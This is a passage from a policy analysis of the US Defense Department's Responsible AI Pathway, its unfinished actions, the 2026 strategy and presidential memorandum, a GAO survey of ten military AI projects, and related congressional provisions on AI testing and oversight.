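When DoD replaces a document, it states that it has done so. GAO recorded, for example, that DoD's 2023 AI strategy superseded two earlier strategies. The 2026 strategy contains no such statement about the Pathway. Hegseth told components to follow a May 2021 memorandum on data sharing, but did not mention the Responsible AI memorandum from the same month.

Other evidence also suggests that the Pathway is still in effect. GAO cites it for the roles that DoD guidance assigned "as of January 2026", the month of the new strategy, and CDAO's records still tracked the 64 actions in April. A Department of the Air Force web page listed the Pathway in March, and CDAO's announcement of it was still online in July. The web pages are weak evidence, since offices often leave old documents up.

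The Pathway has the most authority over weapons. Developers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must take account of it as long as the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which refers to it, is in force. Its authority is weaker elsewhere. Hegseth can override it with a memorandum, and the Barrier Removal Board could presumably waive requirements that come from it, because Congress did not write them into law.

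Hegseth also ordered CDAO to make sure all existing AI policy guidance "aligns with" the new strategy. Unlike the orders on benchmarks and contracts, this one has no deadline. CDAO might not have to change much in the Pathway to comply, since most of the 64 actions have nothing to do with vendors' limits or ideological tuning. According to GAO's October report, CDAO's Policy Branch was planning to write or adjust AI policy in line with guidance from the executive branch, which suggests that the work was not finished.

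The 2022 plan may be getting little attention even if it remains in force. In May 2026, Andrew Mapes of CDAO told Federal News Network that the office had refocused on carrying out Hegseth's strategy and the national AI action plan. CDAO now reports monthly to the Deputy Secretary on how fast the new projects are moving. Component leads were supposed to report to a Working Council on the Pathway, but the council had recently gone months without meeting. An official with time for only one of these reports would likely choose the one to the Deputy Secretary.

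### The President's memorandum of June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, addresses AI at all the national security agencies. It rescinded President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". The Pathway is probably not part of that guidance, because DoD issued it more than two years before Biden's memorandum.

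Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the change as a shift from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing speed of adoption. Trump complained in the memorandum that previous administrations had imposed "undue bureaucracy", but the memorandum is closer to DoD's five principles than Hegseth's strategy is. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and calls for "rigorous" testing. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), named "responsible use" as one of the aims.

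The table sets the five principles beside the nearest equivalents in the two 2026 documents.

| DoD's principle | January 2026 strategy | June 2026 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | One accountable leader for each priority project | Commanders and agency heads remain accountable |
| Equitable | No models with ideological "tuning" | No AI that embeds ideological bias |
| Traceable | Open interfaces, with documents that let other firms connect their products | No direct equivalent |
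| Reliable | Constant experiments in the field, with feedback in days | Testing, evaluation, validation and verification |
| Governable | No direct equivalent | People can monitor a system and correct it |

Some of these matches are only approximate. For example, the "accountable" leader of a priority project is responsible for delivering it, while DoD's principle holds people responsible for how the department uses the result.

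Trump also ordered new work that overlaps with the Pathway. The Defense Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence were to submit standard methods for testing national security AI by 3 October, a task close to actions 2.1.1 and 2.1.2. They were also to develop and start using an AI curriculum by then, much like 6.2.1. White House officials were to produce a roadmap by 3 September that would include an AI test range, as in 2.1.3. This work could finish part of what the Pathway called for, or make it unnecessary, without CDAO completing any of its own actions.

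The memorandum could also change the Pathway's standing. Trump gave the department 90 days, until early September, to update Directive 3000.09. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, this made the obscure directive central to a debate in Washington about whether the government has adequate guardrails for AI in war. The debate is difficult largely because people disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the directive's definitions rather than starting again.

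There was no public sign of a new version by early December. If DoD's new version no longer refers to the Pathway, the plan will lose its clearest binding role.

Trump also called for a government-wide policy on AI in national security systems. Once that policy and the other guidance are issued, DoD must align all its relevant AI policies with the memorandum and review them every year. The memorandum gives no date for the first round of changes. Meanwhile, DoD has continued to issue narrower rules, such as procedures for AI-assisted software development that took effect on 8 September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). No later document found so far replaces the Pathway as a whole.

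### Should DoD finish the remaining actions?

If some of the 64 actions are outdated or slow down fielding, leaving them unfinished is not a failure. No official is reported to have made this argument about the 29 unfinished actions, but it fits DoD leaders' general statements about AI. According to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026), Emil Michael, the Under Secretary who now oversees CDAO, has emphasized that the department historically under-deployed AI and must integrate it rapidly. The argument also has some moral force, since troops can die when a useful system arrives late.

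GAO disagrees, calling responsible development "critical" to letting warfighters "quickly and confidently" adopt AI. DoD made the same argument in 2022, and CDAO still makes a version of it, describing technology on its website as "useless without trust". Some military officials also have doubts about the pace. In February, officials told MeriTalk (2026) that the services were struggling to balance speed and safety, and in May the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) reported similar concerns.

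Both sides want DoD to adopt AI quickly, but they disagree about what slows it down. More Responsible AI tasks could slow adoption further if the main cause is paperwork and approvals, but they should help if the main cause is operators who don't trust the tools or commanders who stop using them after a bad failure. The answer probably varies by action.

The international workshop (5.3.3), for example, may no longer matter much. CDAO held a forum on Responsible AI with allied and partner countries in 2024. The United States also launched a political declaration on military AI in 2023, which created a community where states can exchange best practices, according to a senior defense official in an article posted by the 315th Airlift Wing. Neither is an exact substitute, because the workshop was supposed to include academics and companies. But another three-day event would be unlikely to make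 any particular system safer. It would hardly slow fielding either, so the case for dropping it is that it has become redundant.

Yearly training in AI ethics (6.2.5) could be a burden. One hour a year for three million people would take three million working hours, or roughly 1,500 full-time jobs. A shorter course for people who build or operate high-risk systems would take far less time and probably teach them more. However, the Pathway only calls for CDAO to explore yearly training.

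Hegseth's 30-day target makes monitoring after fielding (2.2.3), including reports from operators, more urgent. If a vendor replaces its model every three months, test results from the old version may not apply to the new one, and neither will some of what operators had learned about when the tool fails. DoD then has to rely more on noticing problems during use.

Hegseth's strategy calls for operators' feedback "within days not years", and reports of odd behavior are that kind of feedback. Trump's memorandum requires systems to be controllable, which it defines partly as the ability to monitor them. So 2.2.3 would support both the new orders and the 2022 plan. DoD also seems to need it. In GAO's survey of ten use cases, three respondents were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's outputs, according to EconoTimes. The survey was small, but the components were reporting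 on their own use cases.

Action 2.2.1 may be the hardest case for GAO's position. It requires vendors and developers to supply training and manuals before a system reaches the field, which a vendor might struggle to do for every new model within 30 days of release. DoD could ask for a short note on what has changed and require full retraining only for major updates or high-risk uses. But applying the full requirement to every update would slow fielding.

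Testing is a harder problem because it can delay a system but is also how DoD finds out whether the system works. The Barrier Removal Board may be able to waive tests that the law does not require, which would save time but leave operators knowing less about the system. The testing toolkit (2.1.2) was meant to save time by giving testers ready-made templates and metrics, so slow testing would be a reason to finish it.

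The claim that priorities changed doesn't fit the dates very well either. DoD's count of complete actions stopped at 35 in September 2024, more than 15 months before Hegseth issued the strategy. DoD had planned to finish most of the remaining actions by September 2026, so at the time officials evidently thought those were worth doing.

The more convincing argument is that DoD should revise the list rather than finish all of it. Officials could drop the workshop and say why, limit action 2.2.1 to major updates, and put monitoring and testing first. They would probably need to add actions too, because DoD wrote the Pathway before generative AI spread through the department. For example, they could add a rule for how much testing to repeat when a vendor replaces a model that operators already use.

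## What do the unfinished actions mean for AI systems in use?

Some DoD AI projects appear to lack safeguards that the Pathway's actions should have helped provide. GAO surveyed ten components about one AI use case each. Four said none of their system's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs after deployment. The survey does not show that the unfinished actions caused these gaps, and ten cases are too few to represent the 378 or more that DoD has reported.

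### The ten cases

According to Bot Mutiny, GAO surveyed the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defense agencies. The agencies were the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. All ten answered between 12 June and 14 August 2025. EconoTimes reports that GAO's summaries of the cases were current through March 2026.

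The respondents were officials involved in building the systems, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), by Chiara Eisner. Some of the systems identify battlefield targets, while others process surveillance or help with tactical decisions. GAO also mentions agentic AI.

Eisner's article includes pictures of three of the projects, which involve weapons for counter-camouflage and target recognition. Target recognition software typically compares sensor data with patterns learned from labeled examples, then marks likely targets for an operator. It can miss a tank or mistake a farm truck for one. Counter-camouflage software presumably does a similar job for camouflaged targets, which is harder because an enemy can change its paint or netting after engineers have trained the model.

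Agentic systems take a series of steps, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows, and an operator who sees only the final result may not notice the mistake.

Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, told NPR that some of the ten projects were at an early stage. A "use case" can therefore be a system that troops don't yet rely on, and the 378 probably include some of these too. Some of the gaps are less alarming because the teams still have time to close them.

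### What the components answered

| Subject | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Governance tenet | All 10 had taken at least one step to apply it |
| Oversight bodies | 9 had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | 7 had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | 7 expected it, 3 did not know |
| Operational risks | 6 had identified some, 4 had not |
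| Requirements | 4 said none matched the tenets |

The components did best on governance, the area where DoD finished one of its first actions, the appointment of Responsible AI leads (1.1.2). That may be a coincidence, because setting up a board is easier than changing how engineers build a system. The nine could also include components that had only begun to write an oversight body into their guidance. The Working Council was in DoD's guidance too, but it was not meeting for most or all of the time that components were filling in the survey.

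Any new weapon carries risks in operation, so a team that has identified some has done part of its job. The four teams that had identified none are the greater concern, unless their projects were too new for anyone to have looked for risks.

The press accounts do not show which component gave which answer, so the answers about missing requirements, uncertain monitoring and unidentified risks could all come from the same four projects or involve all ten. Four neglected projects would be a problem for their managers, but one gap in nearly every project would look more like a weakness in DoD's guidance or staffing, which the 64 actions were supposed to address.

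### Monitoring after fielding

Action 2.2.3 called for guidance on monitoring systems after fielding, with a way for operators to report odd behavior. Suppose engineers test a target recognition tool on summer images and a unit then uses it in snow. The tool may miss vehicles, and its operators may be the first to notice. For monitoring to work, someone has to record what the tool marked, compare it with what was there, and have the authority to withdraw the tool if it performs poorly.

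None of the ten components is reported to have ruled out monitoring. "Don't know" is an understandable answer early in a project, but leaving the question open for long is risky. Engineers have to build in a way to record outputs, and somebody has to budget for people to review them, so a team that waits until fielding may have neither the recording tools nor the reviewers.

DoD has not published whether the guidance in action 2.2.3 is complete. Either way, the guidance does not seem to determine by itself whether a team plans to monitor its system. If it was unfinished in the summer of 2025, seven components were planning to monitor their systems without it. If it was finished by then, three components still did not know what would happen to their systems.

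Common guidance could still improve the monitoring that already takes place. One of the seven components might have used "monitoring" to mean an automatic alarm when a model's confidence drops, and another to mean a monthly look at a sample of outputs. With common guidance, both would know how much monitoring is enough for a weapon and how much is enough for a tool that sorts documents.

Monitoring was also part of action 1.3.2, in which the Department of Defense (2022) called for planning guidance that covers "post-deployment monitoring and retraining". The department apparently counted this action among its achievements for fiscal 2024. Less than a year later, three of the survey's ten respondents did not know whether their systems would be monitored. Planning guidance takes time to reach budgets, so the survey may have come too early to detect any benefit.

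### Requirements that don't mention the tenets

The four answers about requirements correspond most closely to 4.2.3, under which the acquisition office was to produce guidance on writing Responsible AI requirements into future contracts. Requirements matter because testers check systems against them and vendors build what their contracts require. Suppose a contract required a tool only to find 90% of vehicles. The vendor would have no duty to make it warn operators when conditions differ from those it was trained on.

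However, the four answers may overstate the problem. Most of the tenets describe what DoD should do as an organization, such as train its workforce, set up oversight and cooperate with allies. These are hard to turn into requirements for a target recognition tool. The five ethical principles fit better because they call for reliable systems that people can shut down. A project could have strict requirements for accuracy and shutdown, and its official could still truthfully tell GAO that none of them matched the tenets. The answers could also understate the problem, because another official might have reported a match based on one vague sentence about trust.

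The four projects did not necessarily break any rule. Czyz told NPR that the tenets come from a memo, which is "not a department instruction", though the department had "signaled" that its staff should implement them. Under the Pathway, components must ensure that their AI follows the ethical principles, but they have considerable freedom in how they do so.

Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons are an exception, because Directive 3000.09 requires them to follow the principles and the Pathway. Some of the ten projects were weapons. If the directive covered any of the four projects without matching requirements, the gap would be more serious, and a reviewer would need to find out whether the project met the directive in some other way.

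### Models the Air Force could not see into

The Air Force told GAO that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency in their data, algorithms or characteristics, according to Bot Mutiny. That lack of transparency conflicts with DoD's principle that AI be traceable.

Two actions in the Pathway were aimed at this, the acquisition toolkit with its standard contract clauses (3.1.1) and the work on intellectual property (3.1.3). Both depend on timing, because a buyer has the most leverage before signing. If the Air Force buys a model without the right to know what data it was trained on, the vendor has little reason to reveal this later and may treat it as a trade secret. An Air Force tester who doesn't know whether the training images included snow has to find out by trial. The tester also can't tell whether the vendor trained the model on the Air Force's test images, which would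 inflate the results.

Independent testing makes up for some of this. The Air Force can run a closed model on its own secret images and count the mistakes without seeing how the model works, but it will only find the failures it thinks to test for.

Other work by GAO suggests that the Air Force was not the only service that lacked help with contracts. In 2023, GAO recommended that the Navy write its own guidance on acquiring AI once DoD had issued guidance for the whole department. In February 2025 the Navy was still waiting for DoD's guidance, which shows how a delay at headquarters can hold up the services too. Several of the Navy's systems commands, which buy and maintain equipment, had started to draft their own policies in the meantime, but separate rules may place different demands on vendors.

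A more recent GAO report found that DoD and three other agencies were not ready to share lessons from buying AI because their policies did not require them to collect those lessons. GAO thought the agencies were missing chances to reuse good practices, including contract terms on data rights and testing. For example, if one Air Force office had negotiated access to a vendor's data, another office might never have heard about it.

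Better contract clauses would not guarantee that vendors are open about their systems. Companies reportedly invested more than $250 billion in AI in 2024, according to the same GAO report, and a vendor with millions of commercial customers may give up a military contract rather than reveal its training data. Finishing action 3.1.1 would probably help most with vendors that depend on DoD and least with the large commercial models that Hegseth wants to field within 30 days of release.

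DoD contracting officers who are adding Hegseth's "any lawful use" wording to contracts could ask for data rights, documentation and testing in the same negotiation.

### Tools on the wrong network

The Marine Corps responded that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. DoD keeps its classified networks separate from the internet, so a tool on a public website is of little use to a team whose data and model are classified. Someone has to approve a copy for the classified network, install it there and keep it up to date.

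CDAO's Responsible AI Toolkit (3.2.1) may therefore be finished but not reaching some of its intended users. If the Marine Corps meant testing tools instead, the testing toolkit (2.1.2) did not fully meet its description in the summer of 2025, because it was supposed to be widely available.

The component leads' yearly reports on barriers (1.2.3) should have alerted CDAO to this problem. Either nobody reported it, or somebody did and the problem was still there in 2025. In the second case, 1.2.3 could still have been completed, because it only required leads to report barriers and did not require anyone to remove them.

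The gap is important even though it appears only once in the survey. Teams working on targeting or intelligence are more likely to need classified data than teams automating office work. If the tools exist only on unclassified networks, they are easiest to use on the projects where a mistake would do the least harm.

### What the respondents asked for

Officials told GAO that they could build AI more responsibly with better access to expertise on the guidelines, or to staff who knew them, according to NPR. This is probably the survey's most direct link between the Pathway and practice, because the people building the systems were asking for something the plan should have provided. Staffing CDAO's Responsible AI office (1.1.1), training (6.2.1) and the yearly program for "champions" (6.3.1) were meant to spread that expertise.

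Czyz called the Responsible AI Division's three staff "a very small number of folks" for such a large responsibility. Even ten people could not have worked closely with every team.

NPR asked the Pentagon when it would act on GAO's recommendations and received no response. NPR also quoted a speech that Hegseth gave at SpaceX in January, nine months before GAO published its report. In the speech, Hegseth called "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years" unacceptable.

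Hegseth's complaint may be fair about much of DoD's bureaucracy, but it does not apply well to the gaps in the survey. A project manager can decide who will monitor a system without a committee, and could probably write the first list of its operational risks in a week. The complaint applies better to the contract clauses, which lawyers and vendors can dispute for months.

### How far the survey can be taken

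GAO warned that its results do not generalize, so three "don't know" answers in ten cases do not show that about 113 of the 378 use cases have uncertain monitoring. Even if GAO had drawn the ten cases at random, three such answers would fit a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%, at the 95% confidence level. GAO did not present its cases as a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger.

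Any bias could make DoD look better or worse than it is. Components that chose their own cases may have picked projects they were proud of, which would make DoD look better. But a sample with several weapons is likely to be riskier than the full list, and early projects have had less time to put safeguards in place. The officials were describing their own work, and the press accounts do not mention GAO testing any of the ten systems.

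The survey measured safeguards but not harm. The press accounts do not report that any of the ten systems failed in use or hurt anyone. A system may work well without a monitoring plan or fail despite having one, but a plan gives DoD a better chance of discovering a failure before it is repeated.

DoD counted 29 unfinished actions both before and after the survey, so about that many were probably unfinished when the components answered. But it is not publicly known whether the actions that match these problems were among them, except for the staffing of CDAO's office. The survey also came before Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, so it can't show how projects are faring under the new pressure for speed.

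DoD could learn far more with little extra work. CDAO was already asking components for more information to complete its list of use cases. It could add GAO's questions on monitoring, risks and requirements to that request, and ask whether each system is in service yet. Some officials would give answers that made their systems look good, but even those answers would show which systems in use nobody expects to monitor.

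## What did GAO ask DoD and Congress to do?

GAO asked DoD to give the Working Council a charter and to address the Responsible AI Division's staffing needs. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering DoD to carry out older GAO recommendations on AI. These requests do not include finishing, revising or retiring the 29 unfinished actions.

### Two recommendations and an email

GAO addressed both recommendations to the Secretary of Defense, but CDAO would carry them out. The charter would set the council's roles, responsibilities and meeting frequency. GAO also recommended that CDAO "take action to address Responsible AI workforce needs" so that DoD could meet its objectives.

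DoD agreed with both recommendations in an email, according to Bot Mutiny. In late October, EconoTimes reported that GAO listed both as open and had set no completion date, which was to be expected ten days after publication.

DoD agreed to the staffing recommendation even though CDAO officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the restructuring. DoD could agree because GAO did not tell it to fill the seven empty positions. CDAO could hire people, borrow them from its other branches, or conclude that a restructured division needs fewer than ten positions. The last option would lower the vacancy rate without adding anyone, and GAO would have to decide whether it met the recommendation.

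The charter should be easier, because CDAO can draft it largely by itself and anyone who reads it can check whether it sets a meeting frequency. A charter that has the council meet "as needed" should not satisfy GAO.

### What the remedies could do for the 29 actions

GAO had some reason not to recommend finishing all 29 unfinished actions, since DoD had set the 64 actions for itself and some may no longer be worth doing. But GAO could have asked DoD to review the list and decide which actions to finish, change or drop, and its reason for not doing so is less clear.

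GAO posts the status of each recommendation on its website and updates it when an agency acts. Because GAO made no recommendation on the 29 unfinished actions, the public won't be able to tell from these updates whether DoD completes or abandons any of them.

A working council with a charter would help most where one office is waiting for another. For example, the acquisition office needs CDAO's standard contract language for its guidance on contracts (4.2.3). At a quarterly meeting, the acquisition office's representative could ask CDAO for a delivery date, and the council could take a dispute to CDAO's senior governing council. The charter could also make the unfinished actions a standing agenda item. But council members cannot give another office money or staff, and the number of completed actions did not rise after the council resumed.

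Filling all ten positions would nearly complete one action, staffing CDAO's Responsible AI office (1.1.1). The new staff could also write the missing adoption metrics (1.1.3) and advise other offices, though components would still need their own people.

Neither recommendation covers the lack of metrics that Bureaucracy Times reported, so DoD could do everything GAO recommended and still be unable to tell Congress how many of its AI systems follow the principles.

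### Why GAO turned to Congress

GAO directs its recommendations to agencies. When it wants Congress to act, it writes a "matter for congressional consideration", which is a nonbinding suggestion. GAO typically uses one when an agency lacks the legal power to fix a problem, or has had the power for years and not used it.

GAO suggested that Congress consider directing DoD to implement GAO's earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce, which were still open in May 2026. The workforce recommendations overlap with action 6.1.1, on identifying AI expertise, so implementing them could help finish that action, which is probably still incomplete.

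An order from Congress would also make these recommendations stand out among DoD's open GAO recommendations, which numbered 1,567 in July 2026, according to the website Legis1. GAO had marked 53 of them as priorities, down from 79 a year earlier. DoD had implemented only 17 of those 79, and GAO had removed the priority label from 16 others.

Congress could write the recommendations into law with a deadline, or go further and withhold money, as it did in the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, the yearly law that sets defense policy. The act limits funds for a project to connect the services' command systems until DoD supplies a framework for guiding investment and measuring progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). A similar condition on CDAO's budget would get attention,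 but it could also delay useful projects because one document is missing.

### The collaboration recommendation from 2022

The recommendation on collaboration comes from GAO-22-105834, a report GAO published in March 2022, three months before the Pathway. GAO had reviewed DoD's plans, interviewed officials and surveyed the department. It found that none of nine AI strategies and plans fully described the resources and risks involved, and that DoD's inventory of AI activities left out classified ones. DoD organizations worked together on AI, but no guidance clearly defined who was responsible for what.

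GAO made seven recommendations, and DoD agreed with all of them. Six are now closed. In the one still open, GAO asked the Deputy Secretary to finalize and issue "guidance and agreements" defining the roles of the military services and other DoD organizations that collaborate on AI. DoD officials told GAO in 2022 that they were already writing such guidance.

| Date | What DoD did or promised |
|---|---|
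| March 2022 | Agreed with the recommendation |
| September 2024 | Expected to publish CDAO's charter by October, then a "capstone" directive on the components' roles |
| November 2024 | Issued the charter |
| August 2025 | Had not published the capstone directive, and ordered an update to the charter after moving CDAO |
| August 2026 | Was still coordinating both documents, and estimated completion by April 2027 |

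CDAO's charter establishes the office and its powers, and GAO wants a separate charter for the Working Council. DoD was only a month late with CDAO's charter, measured against its September 2024 estimate. The capstone directive matters more for this recommendation because it would set out the components' responsibilities to each other. If DoD meets its new date, the directive will have taken five years.

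The August 2025 reorganization explains some of the delay, since DoD had to revise a nine-month-old charter, but not the three years of delay before that. DoD's agreement with the 2026 recommendations is therefore weak evidence that it will act on them soon. Officials could also delay the council's charter until the other two documents are finished if they decide to settle CDAO's role first, though nothing GAO has published requires that order.

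DoD's record on the other six recommendations is better, but GAO did not always require much to close them. For example, GAO had asked for AI guidance that included key performance indicators (measures of whether the work is succeeding). It closed that recommendation because DoD's 2023 strategy said officials would establish such indicators and guidance in 2024 set out a process for doing so. The recommendation covered AI in general, and the process had evidently not produced the Responsible AI metrics that the Pathway called for.

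GAO also accepted substitutes. It had asked for a roadmap for the Joint Common Foundation, a shared platform for developing AI. DoD merged key parts of the platform into another system and later stopped supporting it. GAO closed the recommendation anyway, because DoD had supplied a roadmap and the platform's users had adopted alternatives. DoD could reasonably treat actions in the Pathway the same way, by recording when a newer tool or policy had replaced an action and showing that people used the replacement.

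### What Congress had already ordered

Congress passed the fiscal 2026 act in December 2025, ten months before GAO's report, but Section 1533 of the act overlaps with much of the Pathway. It requires DoD to set up a team, led by CDAO, to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework must cover performance, testing, security and compliance with DoD's ethical principles.

This puts the principles in federal law, and the January 2026 strategy cannot remove them. The Barrier Removal Board could not cancel the framework either, though it might be able to waive a particular test that DoD included in it.

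The act also has something most of the 64 actions lack, namely dates. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, list five for section 1533:

- 1 June 2026: DoD sets up the team.
- 1 January 2027: it names leads for specialized areas.
- 1 June 2027: the team finishes the framework and a governance structure.
- 1 January 2028: DoD finishes assessing its major AI systems.
- 31 December 2030: the team disbands.

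DoD must brief the defense committees within 30 days of significant milestones, which gives Congress a regular chance to ask about progress. But Basumallik and colleagues think this schedule may be too slow because companies release new frontier models many times a year. They also point out that Congress did not define "governance structures" or set a minimum standard of performance.

A bigger weakness is the definition of a "major" system, which requires at least 500 users a year within DoD and excludes systems used only for research or testing. It would cover a widely used chatbot for writing memos but not a targeting tool used by 40 analysts, even though the tool's mistakes could kill people. The early-stage projects in GAO's survey would also fall outside the definition until DoD deployed them. The law calls for levels of assessment based on the risk of each use, so the team could decide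 to cover dangerous systems with fewer users, but the deadline for completed assessments applies only to major systems.

Section 1535 created a steering committee on advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most mental tasks). The Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, which must write a policy on evaluating and governing such systems and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. Congress required the committee to meet at least every three months, and GAO now wants a similar rule for the Working Council.

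That rule may not be enough, because Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own, and Basumallik and colleagues worry that its senior members will hand the work to subordinates. DoD was supposed to set up the committee by 1 April 2026, but they found no public evidence by 30 June that it had. DoD did not have to announce the committee, so it may have been meeting by then. In March, Senator Jim Banks had asked Defense Secretary Hegseth for a briefing on the plans for the committee.

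CDAO also has to create a task force on "sandboxes", isolated computing environments where staff can try out AI without affecting working systems. These new duties could take experts' time away from the Pathway. But they could also produce some of what the Pathway called for, since a framework for testing models is close to actions 2.1.1 and 2.1.2.

Other provisions deal with security and weapons. Section 1512 requires a policy on protecting AI systems from threats such as data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from. If DoD waives Directive 3000.09, the weapons directive, section 1061 requires it to notify Congress and explain why within 30 days. An earlier act already requires DoD to brief Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive, so Congress should learn if DoD's update drops the reference to the Pathway, even if there is no public announcement.

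### The fiscal 2027 bill

Congress had not finished the next authorization act when GAO published its report. By 15 October 2026, the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Lawmakers had written both versions before GAO published its findings, so their first real chance to act on its suggestion was in negotiating the final text. By early December, there was no public sign that Congress had taken up the suggestion.

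The Senate version would still do a lot for oversight. The Senate Armed Services Committee says its bill would write DoD's review process for autonomous weapons and AI capabilities into law, with standards for human judgment, testing requirements, and a list of prohibited uses. It would also create a central repository for incident reports. This goes further than the Pathway, which only required CDAO to explore whether a new review procedure was needed (1.4.1). The repository could help with another gap by letting a unit whose target recognition tool failed in snow warn other units that use it.

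The same bill would make contractors justify restrictions on technical data. That could help DoD in the intellectual property negotiations covered by action 3.1.3, though the requirement may not apply to the data a company used to train a commercial model. The committee also wants DoD to deploy AI agents "at scale and speed", so its members evidently see stricter review and faster adoption as compatible.

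Representative Harrigan's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* would amend a 2018 law to put CDAO in charge of a set of coordinated AI activities. It is unclear whether the House adopted the amendment. A separate Senate bill, S. 4656, would have the Defense Secretary consult CDAO when deciding which large AI models count as "frontier" models. A stronger legal role might help CDAO get cooperation from other offices, but neither proposal would by itself fill CDAO's vacancies.

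Going by how their sponsors and outside analysts describe them, none of these provisions mentions the Pathway or requires DoD to finish any of its 64 actions.
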